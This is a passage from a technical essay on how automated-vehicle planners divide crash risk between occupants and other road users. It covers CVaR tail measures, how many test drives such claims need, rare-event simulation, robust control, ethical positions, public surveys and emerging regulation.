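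The results can differ in this way even if both studies are right. Let *E* be the occupants' risk, *A* the risk of others, and *F* everything else the planner cares about, such as delay. The egoistic plan minimises *F* + *E*, and the collective plan minimises *F* + ½(*E* + *A*). Each plan is at least as good as the other by its own standard:

$$F_{\text{ego}}+E_{\text{ego}}\le F_{\text{col}}+E_{\text{col}}$$

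$$F_{\text{col}}+\tfrac12(E_{\text{col}}+A_{\text{col}})\le F_{\text{ego}}+\tfrac12(E_{\text{ego}}+A_{\text{ego}})$$

Adding the two lines removes *F* and leaves

$$E_{\text{col}}-E_{\text{ego}}\;\ge\;A_{\text{col}}-A_{\text{ego}}$$

So switching to the collective objective can't help the occupants by more than it helps the others. It can still help both groups, or help the others at the occupants' expense. (The proof covers a single plan from a given position. Over a whole drive, with replanning at every step, it describes a tendency.)

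The price of delay can decide between these outcomes, as an invented choice between three manoeuvres shows:

| Manoeuvre | Cost of delay | Occupants' risk | Others' risk | Egoistic total | Collective total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Move over | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Slow down | *D* | 0.5 | 1 | *D* + 0.5 | *D* + 0.75 |

If *D* is 1, the egoistic planner keeps going, because slowing down would reduce its occupants' risk by only 0.5. The collective planner slows down because the gain for others justifies the delay, and this also halves the occupants' risk. If *D* is 3, the collective planner moves over instead, which halves the others' risk and raises the occupants' by 50%.

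The collective planner of Tolksdorf and colleagues resembles the case where delay is heavily penalised. On average, it travelled within 2% of the egoistic planner's distance in all three sets of scenarios. The egoistic planner already reduced its own risk as far as its objective justified, so a different objective that gave up almost no progress was likely to raise that risk.

Training gives the selfish version of EthicAR less incentive to reduce its own risk, because it only has to keep its average cost below the limit. Once it does, the multiplier λ falls and training again favours speed and progress. A policy that counts everyone's risk can therefore improve the occupants' safety too. The ethical version may have done so by driving more cautiously under its effectively stricter limit. Li and Okhrin report slightly gentler acceleration for it, which would fit this explanation, but without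 travel times it remains a guess.

Li and Okhrin attribute this to smoother, more considerate driving, which they say makes interactions safer for everyone. Testing that explanation would require road users who respond to the car, and the August text doesn't specify whether those in its simulations did.

### Average risk and each group's tail

Neither study reports a CVaR for either group, but an average and a standard deviation together set an upper bound on it. For an average μ and a standard deviation σ, the CVaR of the worst 5% can't exceed

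$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{0.95}{0.05}}\approx\mu+4.36\,\sigma$$

If Li and Okhrin's ± figures describe variation between scenarios, the possible range of each CVaR at a cost limit of 0.6 is:

| | Selfish version | Ethical version |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle, worst 5% of scenarios | 0.041 to 0.102 | 0.029 to 0.099 |
| Others, worst 5% of scenarios | 0.099 to 0.404 | 0.071 to 0.394 |

The ethical version's averages are nearly 30% lower, but its results are slightly more spread out, so the upper ends are almost the same for both versions. Either version could have the worse tail for its occupants. Li and Okhrin's plotted distributions may help determine which does, but the worst 5% of 75 scenarios is fewer than four.

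Tolksdorf and colleagues report the highest combined risk in each scenario, averaged over all scenarios, and on this measure too the collective planner did at least as well as the egoistic one. But the average can hide scenarios with very high peaks, and it combines the car's risk with everyone else's. At the merges, under the lowest uncertainty, the standard deviation of total combined risk between scenarios was more than three times as high for the altruistic planner as for the egoistic one. This suggests that some scenarios turned out very badly under the altruistic objective, but it doesn't show who bore the risk in them.

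Tolksdorf and colleagues may already have the data for a better answer. They recorded the car's risk and the other road users' risk in every simulation, whichever objective the planner was using. They ran each of the 683 scenarios seven times, so they could calculate a separate CVaR for each group from 4,781 simulated drives.

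## How much testing does a claim about the tail need?

EthicAR's 75 test scenarios are too few to measure a tail, because the worst 5% contains fewer than four of them. If a policy completes 75 independent drives without a crash, its true crash rate could still be almost 4% at 95% confidence. A policy that crashes with probability *p* on each drive has a (1 − *p*)<sup>75</sup> chance of completing all 75 without a crash, which is 5% when *p* is 3.9%. At the same confidence level, *n* drives without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 3/*n*.

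### Drives, crashes and groups

A CVaR estimate depends mainly on the drives in the tail, and 100 examples from the worst 1% take 10,000 drives. For *n* independent drives and a tail share *s*, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its sampling error) is roughly

$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+(1-s)\,m^2}{n\,s}}$$

where σ² is the variance of the costs within the tail and *m* is the gap between the upper quantile and CVaR. The product *ns* is the number of drives in the tail. The table applies the formula to an invented policy whose costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small costs are common and large ones progressively rarer.

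| Share of worst drives | True CVaR | Tail drives in 1,000 | Standard error with 1,000 drives | Drives for a 95% margin of ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 380 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 100 | 0.14 | 670 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 50 | 0.20 | 940 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 10 | 0.45 | 2,400 |

The same precision for the worst 0.1% takes about 12,300 drives.

Crash costs are harder to estimate, because most drives have a cost of zero. If a policy crashes in one drive in 1,000, with the same harm each time, then 10,000 drives contain about ten crashes, give or take three. The estimated CVaR then has a standard error of about a third, whether it covers the worst 5% of drives or the worst 1%, because the same few crashes determine both. Reducing the standard error to 10% requires about 100 crashes, or 100,000 drives, and twice as many if harm varies so much between crashes that its standard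 deviation equals its mean.

Comparing two policies takes even more drives. Suppose a tail penalty lowers the crash rate by 30%, from 1 to 0.7 per 1,000 drives. A tester needs about 150,000 drives per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If cyclists are the victims in a tenth of the crashes, detecting the same 30% reduction for cyclists takes about 1.5 million drives per policy. Running both policies through identical traffic can reduce these numbers, because some of the chance variation cancels out. But driving the same 75 scenarios 2,000 times doesn't provide 150,000 independent drives. Extra test drives also don't average out the differences between training runs, so testing a claim about a training method requires several trained policies.

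*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the human crash rate in Michigan at three per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, an automated car would need to drive a million miles on real roads without a crash. For a death rate of one per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average, it would need to drive 300 million miles without a death. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* likewise estimates that evaluating an automated car's safety in ordinary traffic takes hundreds of millions of miles.

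### Reaching rare events sooner

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the natural probability of a simulated drive *x*, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulator. The estimate of the average cost is

$$\hat J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,C_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one drive in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in a fifth of those drives. The crash rate is 2 in 100,000, so ordinary simulation needs 5 million drives to produce 100 crashes. If a tester instead makes the pedestrian step out in half of all drives, 1,000 drives produce about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, which is still 2 in 100,000, but the test needs 5,000 times fewer drives.

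The tester can use the same weights to calculate a CVaR by sorting the drives by cost and, starting from the worst, adding up their weights, each divided by *n*, until the total reaches the chosen share.

This works only if the natural probabilities are right. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the tester assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, however many drives the tester runs. The altered simulator must also give every drive that could end in a crash some chance of occurring.

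Uneven weights can cancel out the savings. Each drive's weight is a product of one ratio per step, and over hundreds of steps these products can differ enormously. If a single crash carries half of the total weight, the sample is no more informative than four equally weighted crashes. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenes for this reason. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points to Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities, which give error limits for weighted samples of any size without assuming a particular distribution. But Hoeffding's limit depends on the largest possible value, so it becomes very loose if even one weight could be huge.

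Training simulated traffic to be adversarial automates the choice of which events to make more common in tests. In 2023, a University of Michigan team trained simulated vehicles to challenge the car under test. According to Mcity, the university's test facility, the team cut the long uneventful stretches from the training data, leaving only the dangerous moments. The team reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

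A successor appears in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). At each step, the software identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For each move that vehicle could make, the software multiplies the move's natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash, and makes moves with a high product more common. The other vehicles drive normally, which helps keep the weights from varying too much.

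The testers treat the tested car's software as a black box, and their crash estimates use a model of a human driver in place of the car. A car with a weakness that human drivers lack may therefore crash after a move that the method rates as harmless. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe mixing in natural behaviour to limit the effect of such errors, but their printed formula omits this.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about three times per 1,000 miles in a test of about 3,500 simulated laps, which took 936 hours of computing. Its crash rate was roughly 1,000 times that of human drivers. Ordinary simulation would produce 100 such crashes in about 33,000 miles, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for a car as safe as a human driver.

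*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a harder test, applying two learned search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. In the test scene, another vehicle cuts in and noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Both methods found rare failures where ordinary random simulation found none. These failures are useful for fixing the truck, but a list of them can't be used to estimate how often they occur unless it comes with valid weights.

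Extreme value theory takes a different approach and extrapolates from near misses to crashes. Let *X* measure how dangerous a drive became, and choose a high threshold *u*. For many distributions, the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than *y* approximately follows

$$P(X>u+y)\approx P(X>u)\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{b}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where the scale *b* and the shape ξ come from fitting the formula to the drives above the threshold. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes *e*<sup>−y/b</sup>.

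For example, let *X* be the hardest braking a car needs to avoid a collision. In a made-up sample of 10,000 drives, 100 require more than 4 m/s², and the fit gives *b* = 0.6 and ξ = 0. If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the estimated crash rate is 0.01 × *e*<sup>−4/0.6</sup>, or one drive in about 79,000. Observing 100 such crashes would take nearly 8 million drives, almost 800 times as many as in the sample.

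But 100 near misses determine ξ only to within about ±0.2. With *b* fixed, the crash rate is one in 6,900 at ξ = 0.2 and zero at ξ = −0.2. The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them without ever having had a similar near miss.

### Is the simulated tail the real one?

All of these methods depend on how well the simulator represents real traffic. In the simulator that Liu, Wang and colleagues used, each driver sometimes fails to notice one of the six nearest vehicles. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data, but the rates are close partly because the researchers adjusted the probabilities of such errors to match real crash statistics. The comparison also covers only traffic among human drivers, who may react differently to an automated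 car that stops for no visible reason.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also gave Autoware the true positions of the objects around it instead of testing its sensors, so the crash rate excludes crashes in which the car failed to detect something. They graded severity by the difference in speed at impact, but their highest category starts at 15 mph, so a difference of 16 mph counts the same as one of 50. The crash types they describe in this test are all between vehicles. Pedestrians appeared in a separate set of staged scenarios, where Autoware hit none at a crosswalk but hit someone crossing elsewhere in 79% of runs. Those scenarios deliberately overrepresent dangerous situations, so the 79% is not a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

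*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies three kinds of bias in existing simulations of dangerous traffic: in how drivers behave, in how vehicles move and in how often different situations occur. Its system, CrashSim, retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) similarly argues that the simplified traffic models common in rare-event simulation can make simulations less realistic. Its method searches for dangerous movements directly and penalises departures from normal traffic.

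### CVaR and wrong probabilities

A tail penalty offers some protection if the simulator gets the frequency of a hazard wrong. This follows from a second formula for CVaR, known as its dual form. With *s* as the tail share (many papers write α),

$$\text{CVaR}(C)=\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}[\rho\,C]\qquad\text{with}\quad 0\le\rho\le\frac{1}{s},\quad\mathbb{E}[\rho]=1$$

Here ρ multiplies the probability of each outcome. CVaR is the highest average cost possible when no multiplier exceeds 1/*s* and the new probabilities still add up to 1.

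For the worst 5%, the largest multiplier is 20. Suppose that 1% of drives have a cost of 100, 9% have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of zero, for an average of 1.9. The worst choice of multipliers raises the weight of the 1% to 20% and gives the remaining 80% to the drives with a cost of 10, so the average becomes 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. Directly averaging the worst five drives in 100, one with a cost of 100 and four with a cost of 10, also gives 28.

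So if the simulator underestimates the frequency of any outcome by a factor of up to 20, the real average cost is still at most 28, though the real tail can be worse. If it underestimates frequencies by a factor of up to four, the real CVaR of the worst 5% is at most the simulated CVaR of the worst 1.25%, which is 82 in this example. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) uses the dual form to turn training against a fixed amount of model error into an easier risk-sensitive problem. It also covers errors that depend on the policy's decisions.

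Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, showed that over a sequence of events the limit applies to the product of the steps' multipliers, which can be no more than 1/*s*. A factor of 20 can cover one badly misjudged step or many slightly misjudged ones. In a drive of 300 steps, the whole factor is used up if the simulator's probability of the dangerous development is 1% too low at every step, because 1.01<sup>300</sup> is about 20.

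Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the multipliers change only the likelihood of events that already have some probability. CVaR therefore guards against misjudging how often known hazards occur, but not against hazards absent from the simulator.

Chow and colleagues compared two policies on a grid map where a simulated vehicle had to reach a destination without hitting any of 80 obstacles. The risk-neutral policy minimised the average cost, and the CVaR policy minimised the average cost of the worst 11% of outcomes. After computing both policies, they ran each one 20 times on each of 20 altered maps, in which every obstacle had a 50% chance of having moved to a neighbouring square. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of its 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in five. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's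 average cost was 4% higher because it took slightly longer routes.

This is a large improvement with a small downside, but the dual formula doesn't fully explain it. The altered maps put obstacles in squares that were free on the original map, which is more than a change in the probabilities of known moves. The CVaR policy probably benefited from keeping farther away from every obstacle, which can also help against unknown hazards, but only by luck.

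The algorithm used in this experiment also has a flaw: it can miss the best CVaR policy, however finely it divides the range of tail shares. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each tail share instead of one for all. Neither the proof nor the recommendation affects the dual formula or the failure counts on the altered maps.

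### Widening the margin when the car is unsure

Distributionally robust control is a partial answer to hazards that the model represents badly. It doesn't rely on one estimated distribution, but considers a whole set of them and prepares for the worst. Ham and Ahn (2025), in *DRO-EDL-MPC*, applied the idea to a planner whose perception is learned but whose driving is not. The planner has to satisfy

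$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{D}}\;\text{CVaR}^{P}(\ell)\le 0$$

where ℓ is positive if the car is too close to an obstacle, 𝒟 is the set of possible distributions, and the CVaR covers the worst 10%. The size of 𝒟 comes from evidential deep learning. The perception network predicts a range of possible bell curves for the obstacle's position, and 𝒟 contains those within a 90% confidence region. Unfamiliar input should widen the range, which makes the car keep more distance.

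Ham and Ahn ran each method 100 times in the CARLA simulator with a stationary obstacle. In the familiar case, the obstacle was a car, the only kind of object whose position they had trained the network to estimate. In the unfamiliar case, it was a motorcycle, and the laser scanner was mounted at a different height.

| Safety rule | Familiar: reached destination | Familiar: collided | Unfamiliar: reached destination | Unfamiliar: collided |
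|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate of position | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR with one estimated distribution | 93% | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| CVaR with a set of fixed size | 29% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| CVaR with the evidential set | 100% | 0% | 95% | 2% |

Plain CVaR prevented most collisions with the motorcycle, but 28 of 100 runs still ended in one. Both robust rules lowered this to two, and the evidential rule still let the car reach its destination. With only 100 runs, a measured collision rate of 2% means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the runs show a clear improvement over plain CVaR but don't measure the remaining risk precisely. Plain CVaR also estimated its distribution from only five predictions, which may have made it look worse.

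A separate detector trained on more kinds of objects supplied the motorcycle's outline in the camera image, so the motorcycle wasn't completely unknown to the car. If that detector had missed it, the car would have had no position estimate to widen. The test also included no moving road users.

### What to report

A result about tail risk is hard to interpret without the tail share, the severity of the crashes, a confidence interval, a separate figure for each group and the progress lost. The table gives an invented example with 100,000 independent drives per policy. The intervals assume that harm per crash has a standard deviation of 0.2.

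| | Risk-neutral policy | Policy with a tail penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that hurt a cyclist | 60 | 30 |
| Average harm to the cyclist in each | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Cyclists' CVaR, worst 0.1% of drives (95% interval) | 0.42 (0.31–0.53) | 0.18 (0.11–0.25) |
| Crashes that hurt the occupants | 10 | 20 |
| Average harm to the occupants in each | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Occupants' CVaR, worst 0.1% of drives (95% interval) | 0.03 (0.01–0.05) | 0.06 (0.03–0.09) |
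| Average trip time | 310 s | 325 s |
| Unfinished trips | 0.1% | 0.4% |

If no crash hurts both groups, a pooled count would show only that crashes fell from 70 to 50. The separate figures show a clear benefit for cyclists, whose CVaR fell by 0.24 (interval 0.11 to 0.37). The occupants' CVaR doubled, but the interval for that change runs from −0.01 to 0.07, so the increase could be due to chance. The researchers would need about 340,000 drives per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of that size.

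## Who should bear the remaining risk, and who may decide?

More test drives could show whether the tail penalty in the invented test above really raised the occupants' risk, but not whether the increase would be fair. When a car can't protect everyone by slowing down, someone has to decide how to divide the risk.

### Five positions on dividing the risk

The simplest position is to minimise total harm, on the premises that an injury is equally bad whoever suffers it and that more injury is worse than less. The philosopher Brian Berkey illustrates its appeal with a case in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*. On a cliffside road, a bus carrying 31 people has swerved into the lane of an automated car. If the car stays in its lane, there is about a 90% chance that the bus will go over the cliff, so about 28 deaths are expected. If the car steers into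 the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying and the bus has a 99% chance of escaping unharmed, so at most about 0.4 deaths are expected.

The main objection to minimising total harm is that it ignores who bears the harm, so the same people could lose every time. Berkey replies that people don't know in advance which side of a conflict they will be on, so minimising total harm tends to even out their risks. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who always travels along a road in the same direction. But the exceptions may be broader, because someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in an automated car is on the same side of every conflict between cyclists and automated cars.

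The aim of minimizing total harm also leaves open how to treat chance. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that a utilitarian doesn't have to prefer a one-in-two chance of one death to a one-in-three chance of two deaths. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67), but the second is less likely to kill anyone.

Those who would protect the worst-off compare people one at a time. The person whom a policy puts at highest risk has the strongest objection to it, so the car should lower that person's risk first. Taken literally, this would justify lowering one person's risk from 0.040 to 0.039 even if it raised twenty other people's from 0.001 to 0.030. A defender can reply that the principle should apply to each person's risk over a year of travel, not to a single manoeuvre. Such a trade would then rarely help the worst-off person, who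 would be one of the twenty on other days.

An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted pedestrians and occupants to receive the same consideration, whether or not they own a vehicle. This could mean giving everyone's injuries equal weight, which amounts to minimizing total harm. It could also mean exposing everyone to equal risk, which is more demanding because a pedestrian struck by a car suffers far more than the people inside it.

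Berkey defends equal risk as a default that needs a morally compelling reason to override it. He argues that safety on the road shouldn't depend on wealth. If automated cars are at first a luxury and favour their occupants, they will shift risk onto people who can't afford them. Berkey puts reducing total harm first and applies equality only where the two don't conflict. This avoids the familiar objection that making the safest people less safe also produces equality, without helping anyone. He acknowledges that his argument from wealth would be much weaker if cheap robotaxi rides became widely available.

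Berkey also thinks pedestrians and cyclists may deserve priority over people in vehicles. Pedestrians expose nobody else to danger by using the road, and cyclists expose others to little. People in cars impose much more risk for their own benefit, so they should bear a larger share of it. On this view, it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants from very serious harm.

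But a child in the back of a robotaxi didn't choose the danger any more than the pedestrian did, and I see no good reply to this objection in Berkey's reasoning. Another objection is that an adult who takes a robotaxi instead of driving may have made the road safer. Berkey's reasoning can accommodate this, because the adult still imposes more risk than someone on foot. It even gives the adult some priority over human drivers, provided those drivers could have afforded the safer option.

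Pedestrians' lack of protection might also justify giving them priority, but a designer can easily count it twice. The harm formula of Geisslinger and colleagues already gives an unprotected person a higher score for the same impact, so any extra weight needs a further justification, such as who imposed the risk.

Finally, a maker or operator may have a special duty to its passengers, who have entrusted it with their safety and can't take the wheel, just as doctors put their own patients first. But a doctor rarely injures a stranger by helping a patient, while Berkey points out that vehicles, unlike most products, can protect their users in ways that endanger other people. A large SUV, for example, protects its occupants but makes crashes worse for people in smaller cars.

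A defender of the duty can answer that people may refuse to buy cars that don't favour them, and everyone would then lose the benefit of safer driving. Berkey agrees that an unfair reduction in risk is better than none, but doubts those are the only options, because an impartial car could still be much safer for its occupants than driving themselves. The duty is a more convincing reason to limit the passengers' risk than to put them first.

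### From a position to an objective

Suppose a car has four ways of passing a cyclist, and none is safer than another for both the cyclist and the car's only occupant. The figures are expected harm per 10,000 encounters.

| Manoeuvre | Occupant's risk, *O* | Cyclist's risk, *V* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| X | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Y | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Z | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Each position then becomes something for the car to minimise:

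| Position | Objective | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | *O* + *V* | X |
| Protect the worst-off | The larger of *O* and *V* | Y |
| Equal risk | The difference between *O* and *V* | Y |
| Priority for the cyclist | *O* + 2*V* | Z |
| Duty to the occupant | 3*O* + *V* | W |
| Priority for the cyclist, with a cap for the occupant | *V*, with *O* no higher than 5 | X |

The size of a weight matters as well as the principle behind it. The car chooses Z only if the cyclist's risk counts more than 1.5 times as much as the occupant's. A designer who wants to give cyclists priority but sets the weight at 1.4 gets X, the same manoeuvre as a designer who minimises total harm. A tail penalty would replace each group's average risk with its CVaR, and the designer would have to choose the weights again.

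Equalising risk and protecting the worst-off give the same result here, but they would differ on a fifth manoeuvre with a risk of 9 for both people. That manoeuvre would score as well as Y on equality, although it would be worse than Y for both people.

A strict order of priorities needs no weights. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order. If the cyclist ranks first, the car chooses Z. It would still choose Z if the cyclist's risk under X were 2.001 instead of 6, because the occupant's risk matters only when the options are exactly tied on the cyclist's risk. Treating all risks below a threshold as equal solves this problem, but someone then has to set the threshold.

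### How the risk measure can change the path

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, combines an order of priorities with thresholds. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking, and each rule has a number for how badly a path breaks it. When the outcome is uncertain, the designer chooses a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ for each rule. A path τ then has the score

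$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau)=\max\{\rho(r_\tau)-\gamma,\;0\}$$

where *r*<sub>τ</sub> is the uncertain size of the violation. A worse score on one rule is acceptable only if the path does better on a higher-ranked one. The method compares candidate paths, which may come from a learned system, but it doesn't train a policy.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. Some pedestrians take slowing down as a sign that the car is giving way, so they are more likely to step out if it brakes. The highest-priority rule is to avoid hitting them, and the size of a violation is the square of the impact speed.

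| Path | Chance that someone steps out | Impact speed if so | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 1.75 |
| Brake hard | 2% | None, the car stops in time | 0 |
| Move over by 1 m | 0.1% | None, the car passes clear | 0 |

Lane keeping comes next in the ranking, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, which have no order between them. With a threshold of zero for these lower rules, the preferred path depends on the measure and threshold for the top rule:

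| Measure for the pedestrian rule | Threshold 0 | Threshold 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Brake hard | Keep speed |
| 99.9% quantile | Keep speed | Keep speed |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | Brake hard | Slow gently |
| Worst case | Brake hard | Slow gently |

In the first column, the car makes an emergency stop under CVaR but keeps its speed under the quantile at the same level. The probabilities, the ranking of the rules and everything else are the same in both cases. The quantile is zero if the car keeps its speed, because the chance of a collision is no more than 0.1%.

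The second column shows a danger of very small tail shares. A car that slows gently hits a pedestrian ten times as often as one that keeps its speed, and its average violation is nearly eight times as high. CVaR still favours slowing gently, because the impact is 12% slower and a tail of 0.1% can't register the extra collisions. At any share above about 0.13%, keeping speed has the lower CVaR. (A threshold of 200 is also far too lenient for a real car, since it tolerates hitting someone at 14 m/s.)

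The four rules account for occupants' discomfort under hard braking but not for their injuries. Yet Wongpiromsarn mentions a crash in Romania in which a Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and hit an oncoming car. A designer who adds a rule for occupants has to decide how it ranks against the rule for pedestrians. If one rule ranks higher, every conflict is settled in favour of the group it protects, except where thresholds make the risks count as equal. If the rules have equal rank, or no order between them, a path that is better for pedestrians and a path that is better for occupants can both count as optimal, and the rulebook leaves the choice open.

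### What people say they would accept

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about cars that must kill either a passenger or people on the road. Each of their six online studies had between 182 and 451 participants, recruited from a paid-task website whose users may not be representative of the country. In the first study, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval was 23% when sacrificing the passenger would save a single pedestrian. The number of lives clearly mattered to participants, but they showed no sign of giving pedestrians priority just for being outside the car.

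The participants were much less willing to buy such a car. In the third study, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that minimised casualties and 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the sixth study, the median was 21 for a car legally required to minimise casualties and 59 for one that was not. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars. They add that the public debate was just beginning and these attitudes could change.

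The preprint *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) examines ordinary driving instead. In December 2021, 1,807 people in Germany saw a picture of an automated car between two other vehicles and chose the car's position, in 99 steps from left to right. A collision was very unlikely, and least likely in the middle, but it would kill everyone involved. The sample was representative by age, gender and region. However, 4,104 people had taken part, and all but these 1,807 failed at least one of two control questions, so the results describe people who understood a fairly abstract task.

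Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though this made a collision more likely overall. The fitted shift was about nine steps with five people on one side and one on the other, compared with one on each side, and six or seven steps when participants imagined themselves inside the automated car. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the study was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one. Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, though this could be due to chance. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92% knew that the middle was the safest position for them, so most people who moved away from it probably understood the risk.

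Krügel and Uhl attribute the contrast with the crash dilemmas to the size of the risk. Someone might enter a burning building to rescue a child if they had a good chance of surviving, but not if death were certain. A small shift in a safety margin is like the first case, because the person who accepts the added risk is likely to survive.

The two teams also asked different questions. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, but not whether anyone would buy such a car. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants also accepted being sacrificed when asked what was moral, and became self-protective mainly when asked about buying. The results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. A study that made participants pay for added risk, as Krügel and Uhl suggest, would be a better test.

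If a policy raises an occupant's chance of dying by one in 100 million per trip, a billion trips will produce about ten extra deaths. Each passenger can still reasonably accept that risk in advance, which is different from agreeing to be one of the people who die.

Neither survey shows how much weight the public would give to tail risk. In Bonnefon and colleagues' scenarios death was certain, and in Krügel and Uhl's study every collision was fatal and only the number of victims varied. A designer who chooses a tail share has to weigh many minor injuries against a few severe ones, and nobody asked the participants about that trade-off.

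### What the authorities ask for

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving came close to the fourth position. Under its ninth rule, those who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't, although programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead uses an overall standard, requiring the government to draw up safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

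The European Commission's expert group addressed the distribution of risk more directly in 2020. According to Krügel and Uhl, the group recommended in its fifth recommendation that automated vehicles adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, and in its sixth it stressed the ethical implications of how these vehicles continuously distribute risk. None of these three texts sets a numerical division of risk between occupants and others or requires a tail measure.

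On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor it after deployment. The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

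The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft. The draft included a duty to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions, which is relevant to the tail, but it didn't specify whose injuries take priority. Published accounts of the adopted rules don't mention upper quantiles, CVaR or how to divide risk between groups.

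Comparing an automated car's total injuries with those of human drivers can hide a transfer of risk. Suppose competent human drivers injure ten occupants and ten other people per million trips. Over the same number of trips, one automated car injures eight of each, and another injures two occupants and 14 others. Both injure 16 people in total, fewer than the human drivers' 20, but the second is more dangerous than a human driver for people outside it.

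The rules exist in two versions, under separate international agreements. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version that doesn't oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). WAM reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but an official of the UN working party expected January 2027. January is more plausible for the version with mutual recognition, because a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July described its entry into force as still to come.

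American regulators asked for public comments on the draft in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). According to a Streetsblog opinion article, the agency said in July that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Those standards, and the UN guidance that was in draft this summer, could still require separate results for occupants and people outside the car.

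### Who should set the numbers, and who should see them

Bonnefon and colleagues name buyers, manufacturers and governments as groups that could decide. Buyers have a reason to choose cars that protect them while hoping that others choose impartial ones, and cyclists have no say in the purchase.

Manufacturers may already be deciding who bears the remaining risk. Krügel and Uhl describe patents from Google and Waymo in which a car multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. The patents don't specify who sets these sizes or how. Another Google patent covers moving sideways away from a truck, even if this brings the car closer to a smaller vehicle on the other side. These patents show that engineers have considered such choices, though they don't prove that any car on the road works this way.

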